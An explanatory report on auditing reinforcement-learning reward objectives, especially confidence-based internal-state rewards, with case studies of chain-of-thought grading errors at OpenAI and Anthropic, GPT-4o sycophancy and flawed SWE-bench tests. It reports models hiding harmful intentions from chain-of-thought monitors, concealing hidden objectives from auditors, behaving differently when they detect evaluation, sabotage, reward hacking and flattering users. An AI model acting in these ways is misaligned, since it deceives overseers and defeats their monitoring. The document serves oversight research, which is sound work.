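# Auditing a training objective when the reward comes from the model's own internal state

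## How reinforcement learning scores a model's answers

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its outputs and adjusting the program so that high-scoring outputs become more common. Developers apply it to large language models after a much longer stage in which the model learns to predict text, and they now rely on it heavily to train models in mathematics and programming.

The score can come from different sources. Suppose a model is asked "What is 17 × 24?", writes out some working and ends with 408. Usually, a short program compares the final answer with an answer key and returns 1 for 408 or 0 for a wrong answer such as 398. Another method uses no key and calculates the score from the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words as it wrote. The score is higher when those probabilities are more concentrated on a few words, which is all "how sure the model was" means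 here. The correct 408 may well score highly, since concentrated probabilities often accompany correct work. But a fluent, mistaken 398 can score even higher, and this method would not detect the error.

Zhao, Levine and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer key with a confidence score in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They trained small versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, using each kind of score with the same algorithm and settings. On a separate set of MATH problems, the 3-billion-parameter model improved from 54.4% correct to 63.6% with the answer key and 61.2% with the confidence score. So the two kinds of score can have similar effects, at least on problems like these. An answer key provides an external reward, which is determined by something outside the model being trained.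 An internal-state reward comes from the model's own probabilities, from agreement among its answers, or from the numbers inside its network.

### One training step

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a policy as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. For a language model, the policy is the model being trained, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the model samples each word from a probability distribution, sixteen attempts at the same question will produce sixteen pieces of reasoning and perhaps only four different final answers. Each attempt, including its reasoning, is called a rollout, and the reward is the single number that a rollout receives.

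*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, producing 512 rollouts. Programs scored every rollout on whether its final answer was correct and whether its reasoning was between the required tags, and the two scores counted equally. The update then changed the model's weights to make the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less so. After 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

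"Better" and "worse" have an exact meaning here. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and it compares each rollout only with the other rollouts for the same question. The result of the comparison is the advantage: take the rollout's reward, subtract the average reward of its group, and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$,

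$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage makes a rollout more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and zero leaves its probability unchanged. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.87. In the basic version, every word of a rollout receives the same advantage, so a bad step that precedes a right answer becomes more probable along with the good ones.

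When all sixteen answers to a question get the same reward, there is nothing to compare, so the question has no effect on the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this is true however many of the answers are wrong. Developers often choose questions to avoid this. Lambert describes a common filter that keeps only the questions the starting model answers correctly between 20% and 80% of the time.

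The formula measures each reward only relative to the others in its group. If half the group scores 2.01 and half scores 2.02, the advantages are −1 and +1, exactly as they would be for scores of 0 and 1. Sixteen wrong answers marked against an answer key all get the same reward, so they don't change the policy. Sixteen wrong answers marked by confidence will almost always get slightly different rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences. A confidence score therefore keeps changing the policy on questions where a key would have left it unchanged. Some developers drop the division. Lambert discusses a variant called Dr. GRPO that does so because the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. Without the division, small differences in reward stay small.

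GRPO also limits how much the policy changes in two ways. Clipping limits how much an update can gain by changing a rollout's probability. A separate penalty grows as the policy's probabilities drift away from those of a reference policy, which is a checkpoint, or a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. In the R1-Zero run, DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The company also generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the model being updated already differed slightly from the one that had generated the rollouts.

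A reinforcement learning run produces thousands of successive versions of the model, of which developers normally save only a few. When the reward comes from an answer key, it hardly matters which version wrote an answer. If the correct answer is 408, any version that gives 408 matches the key. When the reward comes from the probabilities of the model being trained, each update can also change how answers are scored, so the same answer can receive a different reward later in the run.

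### What the usual rewards leave behind

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Formal descriptions of it, such as the one in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025), assume that something outside the model can verify the reward. The simplest such check is an answer key. DeepSeek trained on 26,000 mathematics questions with reference answers and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, and gave a 1 for a match and a 0 otherwise. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. After training, another person can open the file of questions and answers and the program that compares a rollout's last line with the matching entry in the key. If the key has the wrong answer to a question, that person can find the entry, show the mistake to someone else, and work out which rollouts it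 favoured.

Programming tasks often have no single correct answer to list, because many different programs can do the same job. The reward instead comes from unit tests, small programs that run the model's code on chosen inputs and check the output. The test files remain available, along with details of the environment in which they ran. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, stresses that a checking program returns the same score every time and uses almost no resources. The tests can still be poor, and people need not have written them. To prepare its model for reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used 7,655 competition problems whose official tests were not public. It had an earlier model write programs to generate test cases for these problems, discarded the cases that known correct solutions failed, and kept a selection that caught known wrong solutions. Tests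 made this way are still external to the policy, because the files stay the same while the policy changes.

Many qualities people want from a model, such as tact or a clear explanation, can't be checked against an answer key or with a test. For these, developers pay people to read two answers to the same prompt and mark which is better, often on a five- or eight-point scale that is later reduced to a choice of one answer. This produces a table of prompts, paired answers and choices, which is kept with the instructions the annotators followed. A second reader can go through the same pairs and disagree. This disagreement doesn't reveal an error in quite the same sense as a mistake in an answer key, though a pattern of choices that contradicts the written instructions would come close.

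Human labels rarely score rollouts directly, and the arithmetic explains why: 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts come to about 5.3 million. Developers use the labels to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of an answer into one number. Training pushes the number for the chosen answer, $r_c$, above the number for the rejected one, $r_r$, by minimising

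$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. What is left to open is the reward model's weights and the pairs behind them. Nobody can read off from the weights why an answer scored 3.1, but anyone who holds the file can run it on the same rollout and get the same score, up to small numerical differences, or probe it with answers designed to expose a bias.

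The pairs don't have to record human opinion either. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs judged by another of its models, DeepSeek-V3. That model judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and the company kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed. DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

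Learned reward models only approximate the quality of an answer, so the policy can learn to produce answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided using such models on its reasoning tasks for this reason, and in the final stage of training used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. *DeepSeekMath* also explored updating the reward model during the run by training it on the policy's latest outputs. An auditor of that run would need every version of the reward model and a record of which version scored each rollout.

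Files that still exist after training may be unavailable to outsiders. Lambert lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025. By a count of his table, 24 came with open weights and 10 with open data, though two of those 10 released most of the data rather than all of it. He also notes that the default terms of contracts for human preference data often forbid the buyer to publish it. A developer's own staff could still open these files, as could an inspector with the right to demand them.

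### Token probabilities, entropy and activations

Internal-state rewards use three quantities that every language model produces as it runs. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. This product is tiny for a long answer, so programs work with its logarithm.

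Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are at one position. If token $j$ has probability $p_j$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

With logarithms to base 2, two tokens with a probability of 50% each give an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 99% to 1% gives about 0.08 bits. Low entropy means that the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, but it doesn't show whether that token is right.

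Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, between reading the text and producing the probabilities. A hidden state is the list of activations at one position and one layer, which Lambert describes as the model's internal representation of its input. A learned reward model also computes its score from a hidden state, but in its own network, separate from the policy. The reward model therefore counts as external even when, as at DeepSeek, it has the same architecture as the policy plus one extra component.

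*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rewards that a model generates from its own signals into those based on certainty and those based on agreement across several rollouts. We call these confidence reward and agreement reward. Neither uses a document that existed before training. An entropy value, for example, is produced when a particular version of the model processes a particular text, and it is lost unless someone saves it.

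### Why developers look for rewards without a checker

One reason to seek rewards that don't need human labels or answer keys is cost. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000 over roughly six weeks, and adds that buyers must book work on mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Answer keys and test suites also cost money. Zhao and colleagues point to the expert effort behind worked solutions and the software needed to run a model's code. Unlabelled questions cost far less, so a reward that needs only questions lets developers train on much more material. Many tasks also can't be fully scored with an answer key, however much a developer spends. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) addresses cases where a reference answer is unavailable or insufficient.

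The other reason, He and colleagues argue, is that reliable correct answers become harder to obtain as models reach or pass human experts in specialised fields. Zhao and colleagues give the same motive for future models whose work people would struggle to evaluate. The difficulty is real. DeepSeek excluded proofs, a whole class of problems, because it lacked a dependable way to check them. But the same difficulty makes training harder to oversee, because experts who cannot say which answer is right cannot easily tell whether a reward based on confidence favoured it. *What Broke & Why* recommends making a task verifiable whenever possible, which leaves internal-state rewards most attractive on the tasks where they are hardest to check independently.

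## What it takes for a training objective to be auditable

Auditing a training objective means finding out what a run rewarded and whether the scores were right, using evidence that someone other than the developer can examine. An answer key gives an overseer several things that help with this, while other rewards supply only some of them. Five properties make an audit possible. The list is our own synthesis, not an established standard.

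- Readable: a person can read the scoring rule and understand how it turns an answer into a score.
- Recomputable: a second party, working from the saved record, gets the same score for the same rollout.
- Independent: the standard behind the score exists outside the model being scored.
- Disputable: someone can show that a single score is wrong, and can estimate how often such errors occur.
- Stable: the same answer to the same question earns the same score early and late in training.

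A correct answer key has all five. For 17 × 24, the rule is "1 if the final answer matches the key, otherwise 0". Anyone with the key and the checking program can repeat the check. The product was 408 before the model existed, so a score of 0 for 408 would clearly be a mistake. An answer of 408 gets a 1 at both training step 10 and step 10,000.

To make a score recomputable, the record has to include the program that compared the answers with the key, along with its version and settings. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested such programs and found that two settings of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of pairs of answers that were equivalent by construction.

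A reward can be recomputable without being stable. Suppose a developer uses a model's own confidence as its training reward and saves every version of the model. An auditor scores an answer with the version from step 100 and gets 0.6, then scores the same answer with the version from step 5,000 and gets 0.9. Both scores match the developer's log, so the reward is recomputable, but it isn't stable because the same answer gets different scores at different steps. A score from this run therefore means little without its step number.

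### When a score counts as wrong

A score can only be wrong relative to the score it should have been. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) therefore separates the reward the designer intends, $r^*$, from the reward the checker actually gives, $\tilde{r}$. With rewards of 0 and 1, there are two error rates:

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde{r}=1 \mid r^*=0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde{r}=0 \mid r^*=1).$$

The false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of undeserving answers that the checker passes, and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of deserving answers that it fails. If errors depend only on whether an answer deserves the reward, undeserving answers receive $\rho^+$ on average and deserving ones receive $1-\rho^-$. The gap between them is

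$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the $\rho^+$ that right and wrong answers share and leaves a signal proportional to $J$, so at $J = 0$ the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A checker that passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones has $J = 0.75$, so the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers is three quarters of what a perfect checker would give, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

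Estimating either rate requires knowing $r^*$ for at least a sample of answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a way to get such a sample during training. A fast rule-based program scores every answer, and a small language model can recheck the answers it rejects. These "appeals" provide an estimate of the false-negative rate. The estimate depends on the language model's accuracy, but a person can also read the overturned cases and disagree with them.

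### Where the properties come apart

Four hard cases show why one property can't stand in for another.

| Objective | Readable | Recomputable | Independent | Disputable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key with errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large learned reward model, kept fixed | Barely | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Human rater, nothing recorded | Only if written instructions exist | No | Yes | No | Unknown |
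| "Reward certainty", using the model in training | Yes | Only with saved versions | No | Only with outside answers | No |

The top row shows that a reward can have all five properties and still be wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) sampled 600 training items from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries that should answer them. One author proposed corrections, a second checked them, and another joined in when they disagreed, which happened twice. They found and corrected faults in 372 of the 600 items. Across five models, training on the original items gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

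But people could correct the items only because they could inspect them. Zhu and Kang also rechecked a set of mathematics answers that earlier researchers had used as 100% incorrect labels, in experiments that seemed to show that bad labels did little harm. At least 16% of these answers were actually correct. When Zhu and Kang removed them and trained on the rest, the harm was much larger. By inspecting the labels, outsiders could overturn a published conclusion as well as individual scores.

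A large reward model's scores are easy to reproduce but hard to explain. They are only partly disputable, because there is no true value to check a score such as 3.1 against. A critic can still show that the model ranks a worse answer above a better one, and can count how often its rankings differ from human choices. A reward model isn't stable if the developer keeps updating it during the training run, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

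Suppose a developer hires a doctor to score medical answers from 1 to 10, uses the scores in training and keeps none of them. The doctor's judgement doesn't depend on the model, so the standard is independent, but nobody can later find out what score an answer received or show that it was wrong. If the developer logged the answers and scores, a second doctor could review them and object. The scores still wouldn't be fully recomputable, because the first doctor might give the same answer 7 on Monday and 6 on Friday. An auditor could look up the original score but not reliably reproduce it.

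"Reward certainty" is the case that matters most for internal-state rewards. The reward is the negative of the average entropy over the tokens of a rollout. A reader can understand this formula fully and still not know whether it favours 408 or 398, because that depends on which answer the model's weights make more certain. Unlike an answer key, which lists the favoured answers, this rule leaves them implicit in a network that changes with each update.

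The two error rates for this rule depend on what the developer intends to reward. If the developer says the intended reward is certainty, then $\tilde{r}$ equals $r^*$ by definition and the score can't be wrong unless there is an arithmetic error. If the developer intends to reward correct answers and uses certainty as a stand-in, errors are possible, but finding them requires correct answers from another source. An auditor therefore needs to know which the developer meant before anyone can dispute a score.

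Some rewards fall between these cases. *Checking the Checkers* mentions rewards based on the probability that the policy assigns to a reference answer. The standard is independent because a person wrote the reference answer, but the score still comes from the policy. Independence, as defined here, applies only to the standard.

### Auditing the objective and auditing the finished model

An audit of the training objective examines the score that training optimised. An audit of the finished model looks for goals or habits the model has acquired, regardless of what the developer meant to reward. The two audits can produce different results because a reward only makes some of the policy's own rollouts more common. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests might learn to program well, or it might learn to write code that recognises the tests. In monitoring, the developer watches what the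 model does in use and intervenes when something goes wrong. Unlike the two audits, this requires neither a theory of the model's goals nor a record of its rewards.

An audit also doesn't settle whether the objective is a good one. *Checking the Checkers* points out that the intended reward is already a choice. A right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the developer wants valid reasoning, but not if the developer only wants right answers. Two auditors could agree on every score in the log and still disagree about whether to reward valid reasoning or just right answers.

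Marks and colleagues tested how much auditors can learn about a model's goal in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, one team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models and not to reveal this. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, investigated with behavioural tests, analysis of the training data and interpretability tools, which are methods for reading a network's internal activity. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The Google DeepMind paper adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed.

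One failed team is weak evidence about what auditors can do with a model alone, but later work with automated auditors makes the pattern more convincing. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a language-model agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled findings from many parallel runs. The interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

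Sheshadri and colleagues tested an auditing agent that could not search the training data. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or writing programs that only reproduce the expected test results. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours implanted by such narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually.

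The agent's success also depended heavily on how each model had been trained. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The figure fell to 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger kind. An auditor who has only the finished model may not know how it was trained, and so may not know how far to trust an audit that finds nothing.

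Training records therefore help with audits of the model as well as audits of the objective. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) likewise want auditors to have access to training processes, and argue that isolated model evaluations can't support every safety claim. What the records contain depends on the reward. When training uses an answer key, the dataset contains the favoured answers, and someone can search for them there. The records of a run that rewards confidence contain the questions and perhaps the rollouts. An auditor can see which rollouts the reward favoured only if the developer saved their scores or enough of the model to recalculate them.

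### Reward Reports

An auditable reward is of little use to an overseer who doesn't know which reward the developer used or when it changed. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed a standard document for recording this in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. Developers first state who runs the system and the dates when a given reward applies. They explain what they want the reward to achieve and which known failures they have tried to avoid. They also list the measures used in the reward and, separately, "oversight metrics", which they monitor but don't include in the reward. For a reward based on the model's confidence, an obvious oversight metric would be accuracy on a set of labelled questions kept out of training.

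Another section covers the people the system affects and whether they can contest its decisions. In the technical section, developers describe how they built the reward, how they measure its parts and whether those measurements are consistent over time. They then report their evaluations and explain how they will maintain the document, including how often they will review it and which events would require an earlier revision. Gilbert and colleagues regard the changelog, which records each update and the reason for it, as the key difference from other documentation.

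Gilbert and colleagues draw a comparison with model cards, short documents that describe a finished model. They argue that issuing a new card with every update wouldn't be enough for systems with feedback. The effects of a deployed system change as people respond to it, and successive updates can undo earlier efforts to limit harm. Model cards also leave out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would count against those expectations. And users often reach a model through an interface that stays the same while the model behind it changes.

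Gilbert and colleagues' main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and designed to improve through user feedback. Meta had already published the underlying language model and its model cards. The researchers worked with the designers and used this material to write a Reward Report, which raised further questions about how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make the company take it offline, and who could veto its public operation.

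Of the five properties, a Reward Report helps most with readability. Its question about consistent measurement is relevant to stability, but the report does less for the other properties. The template includes questions about how developers store data and whether their code is public, but it doesn't require them to keep everything a second party would need to recompute a score. A developer could complete a report truthfully for a confidence reward and still leave outsiders unable to check a single rollout. BlenderBot's feedback passes through users and later retraining, whereas a reward based on the current model's confidence can change at every update, so a changelog with one entry per release would miss nearly all of those changes.

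### Why good behaviour isn't enough

A simpler view is that this record-keeping doesn't matter much. People use a model for what it does, so overseers should test what it does. If it answers correctly and causes no harm, it makes no difference whether the training reward came from an answer key or from the model's confidence.

For many tasks, it is largely enough to test the trained model's behaviour. Someone who wants competition problems solved learns more from the test accuracy of Zhao and colleagues' confidence-trained model than from any description of its reward. Behavioural audits can also catch serious faults. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind trial at Anthropic in which a human working with an automated agent correctly picked out three sabotaging models from a group of five, though none of the three had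 been trained to hide what it was doing.

A behavioural test needs someone who can tell good behaviour from bad, but internal-state rewards are most attractive on tasks where people struggle to do this. On those tasks, the record of what training rewarded makes up a larger share of the available evidence.

Behaviour is also a poor guide to causes. Zhu and Kang found that most of the training items were faulty by reading them, which a disappointing score on database questions doesn't show. Auditors can also check an objective before training if it already exists by then. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measures in advance, task by task, where a set of programming tests passes wrong programs. Nobody can do the same for the scores a model will later assign from its own changing probabilities.

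A more basic limit applies to models that behave differently when they detect a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats two hypotheses about a model's underlying goals, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, as indistinguishable if they give the same probabilities for everything the evaluator can observe:

$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for every possible dataset } D.$$

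No analysis of the test results can then distinguish the two, even if they would lead to very different conduct elsewhere. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to act differently when the signal was only implicit. The experiment doesn't show how common such models are. Santos-Grueiro also accepts that behavioural tests find real failures and can establish limits on how a model behaves under the conditions tested.

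Auditing the objective doesn't remove this limit, since the same reward can produce models with different goals, but it does add a different kind of evidence. A model that behaves well only when tested can't change what an answer key contained before its training began. A confidence reward offers less protection, because earlier versions of the model being audited produced the scores.

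## What audits of inspectable rewards have found

In 2026, OpenAI discovered that it had unintentionally scored some of its models on their chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. OpenAI's policy is to keep this text out of the reward, but the graders in some reinforcement learning runs had received it. Each grader is a language model that reads the record of a rollout and produces a score, which feeds into the reward. The reward is external because the grader is separate from the model being trained.

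OpenAI has this policy because people and automated monitors read the chain of thought for signs that a model intends to cheat or cause harm. If a grader reads it too, training can favour reasoning that looks good to the grader. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes an earlier OpenAI experiment in which a model penalised for expressing such intentions learned to hide them and kept exploiting shortcuts.

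### Searching old runs for the mistake

OpenAI discovered its accidental grading of chains of thought by building an automatic detector and running it on past training runs, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. The detector searches the material sent to graders for text patterns that mark a chain of thought, according to *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos*, a report by the Mexican news site SDP Noticias. Redwood read a draft of OpenAI's post and discussed it with the company's staff.

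The search worked because a grader's input is ordinary text. OpenAI could compare the text the graders should have received with the text they got, without interpreting either network. The finding therefore depended on readability, the first of the five properties of an auditable objective. Reading a description of the reward would not have revealed the mistake, because the description was correct and the program didn't follow it.

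SDP Noticias lists three kinds of grader that were mistakenly given the chain of thought. One rewarded useful work and scored under 0.6% of samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking and under 1.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Redwood Research instead gives 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, possibly because OpenAI revised its post after Redwood read the draft. Another grader penalised successful prompt injections, in which instructions planted in a web page or file redirect the model, and scored under 0.3% of samples for several models. The third penalised unnecessary requests for confirmation, and the mistake affected the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 as well as GPT-5.3 mini.

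Confidence rewards make this kind of exposure routine. A reward averaged over every token of a rollout scores the chain of thought by design, and the reasoning usually supplies most of the tokens. There is no grader prompt, so a developer can't prevent this by removing the reasoning from it. This exposure doesn't show that the reward makes reasoning less honest, since the reward depends on the tokens' probabilities and not on what the text means.

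### Testing for damage

OpenAI found it harder to tell whether the mistake had changed the models. It first compared graders that saw the chain of thought with graders that didn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the chain of thought but had slightly different prompts. Redwood Research accepts this as evidence against a large effect but points out that the comparison could miss a small one. If a small change of prompt alone makes graders disagree 3% of the time, an extra 1% caused by the chain of thought would be hard to detect.

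OpenAI also measured monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect particular features of a model's behavior, such as whether the model will cause harm. The score is the share of problem cases that a monitor catches times the share of other cases that it correctly clears, so random guessing gets 0.25. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the mistake had no effect on the score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test datasets and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so outsiders can run much of the test themselves.

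OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change a model's chain of thought. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, and the amounts of training tested weren't enough to change the properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded.

Redwood Research concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the mistake would otherwise have caused. Its remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose the model wrote that it wanted power in 0.1% of the rollouts scored by a faulty grader, and the grader marked down only those. The model could learn to stop writing this while its reasoning otherwise stayed the same, and the monitorability score would hardly change. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed such statements at roughly 3%.

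Whether so little pressure could have an effect depends on the size of the run. Redwood multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gets 0.015% of rollouts, but the correct product is 0.0015%, or 15 in a million. On Redwood's rough guess of ten trillion tokens for the whole run, that is about 150 million tokens, a tenth of what Redwood's percentage would give. The correction weakens the argument that the pressure could have an effect but doesn't refute it, because nobody knows how much training it takes to suppress a rare statement. OpenAI withheld the actual size of the run as commercially sensitive.

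Redwood also suggested a more informative measurement, which divides the average difference between scores given with and without the chain of thought by the standard deviation of the reward. Since GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards, this ratio would show roughly how much of the training signal came from the chain of thought. A developer can calculate it only if the graders still exist and can rescore old rollouts.

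Even in Redwood's bad scenario, someone reading the model's reasoning could probably still see it planning a harmful action. They would mainly lose evidence that the model had harmful goals. Redwood also thinks that other causes could matter more than the grading mistake, including training on the outputs of earlier models and rewards for final answers that indirectly change the reasoning. Later work at OpenAI gives this some support. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought, which is an imperfect sign of lower monitorability.

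### What a sample of 100 would have caught

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error in Opus 4.6 exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

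Redwood argues that someone who read 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have caught the larger error, provided they knew what to look for. The arithmetic supports this. If a share $p$ of the inputs is faulty, the chance that a random sample of $n$ includes at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 8% of inputs have errors, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. That chance falls to 78% at an error rate of 1.5%, and to about 1% at 0.01%. Small samples can therefore find common errors with little effort, but they are likely to miss rare ones. Finding rare errors requires an automatic search of all the inputs or extra sampling from the most influential parts of training.

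Redwood also proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to recognise a chain of thought. An auditor changes only the reasoning in a finished rollout and scores it again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the reward depends on the reasoning. This test relies on recomputability, because the auditor must be able to run the original scorer. Redwood guesses that a few hours of work would have revealed the error in the earlier Claude models, and that a process to catch most such errors before training would take one person a couple of weeks.

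In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of the reward. Redwood inferred this from how openly the models described their intention to misbehave, and from what it had heard about the company's efforts. OpenAI's scan later found that some graders had seen the reasoning. Redwood's mistake could be corrected only by checking the training records.

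### The reward behind a flattering chatbot

A reward can also work as written and still have effects its designers didn't want. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, could see the problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

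OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$, the total reward is

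$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}.$$

The candid answer wins at $w = 0$, but the flattering answer wins once $w$ exceeds about 0.29, even though neither score has changed and the primary signal still ranks the two answers correctly.

OpenAI could make this diagnosis because its reward had named parts that staff could read and consider separately. Anyone who reads a flattering reply with a thumbs-up can also argue that it deserved a worse score. The diagnosis is still a judgement, not an experimental result. OpenAI calls it an early assessment, mentions fresher data and the chatbot's memory of past conversations as other possible contributors, and reports no training run that left out only the thumbs signal. It also doesn't publish the signals' weights, so outsiders can't recalculate the balance between them.

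The checks before release had mostly looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its measures in such trials included thumbs ratings, the same kind of data that had gone into the new reward. If users rate agreeable answers higher, a trial that relies on their ratings will favour a model trained to be agreeable. This is a good reason for the separate "oversight metrics" in a Reward Report.

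### Counting faulty tests

The clearest counts of scoring errors come from coding benchmarks. These benchmarks evaluate finished models rather than train them, but they use unit tests to mark programs right or wrong, as many training rewards do, so the same errors can occur in training.

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model can fix reported problems in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI explains that each task has two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model gets the problem report and the code but not the tests, and its fix counts only if every test passes. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

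Faults remained even after this review. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests rejected working programs over details of how they were written. For example, a test might call a function by a name that the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

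These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. But 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82, so at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%, are flawed. The choice of tasks also means that the audit mostly found false negatives, where the tests reject good programs. Tests that are too lenient would tend to be in tasks that o3 passed, which this audit left out.

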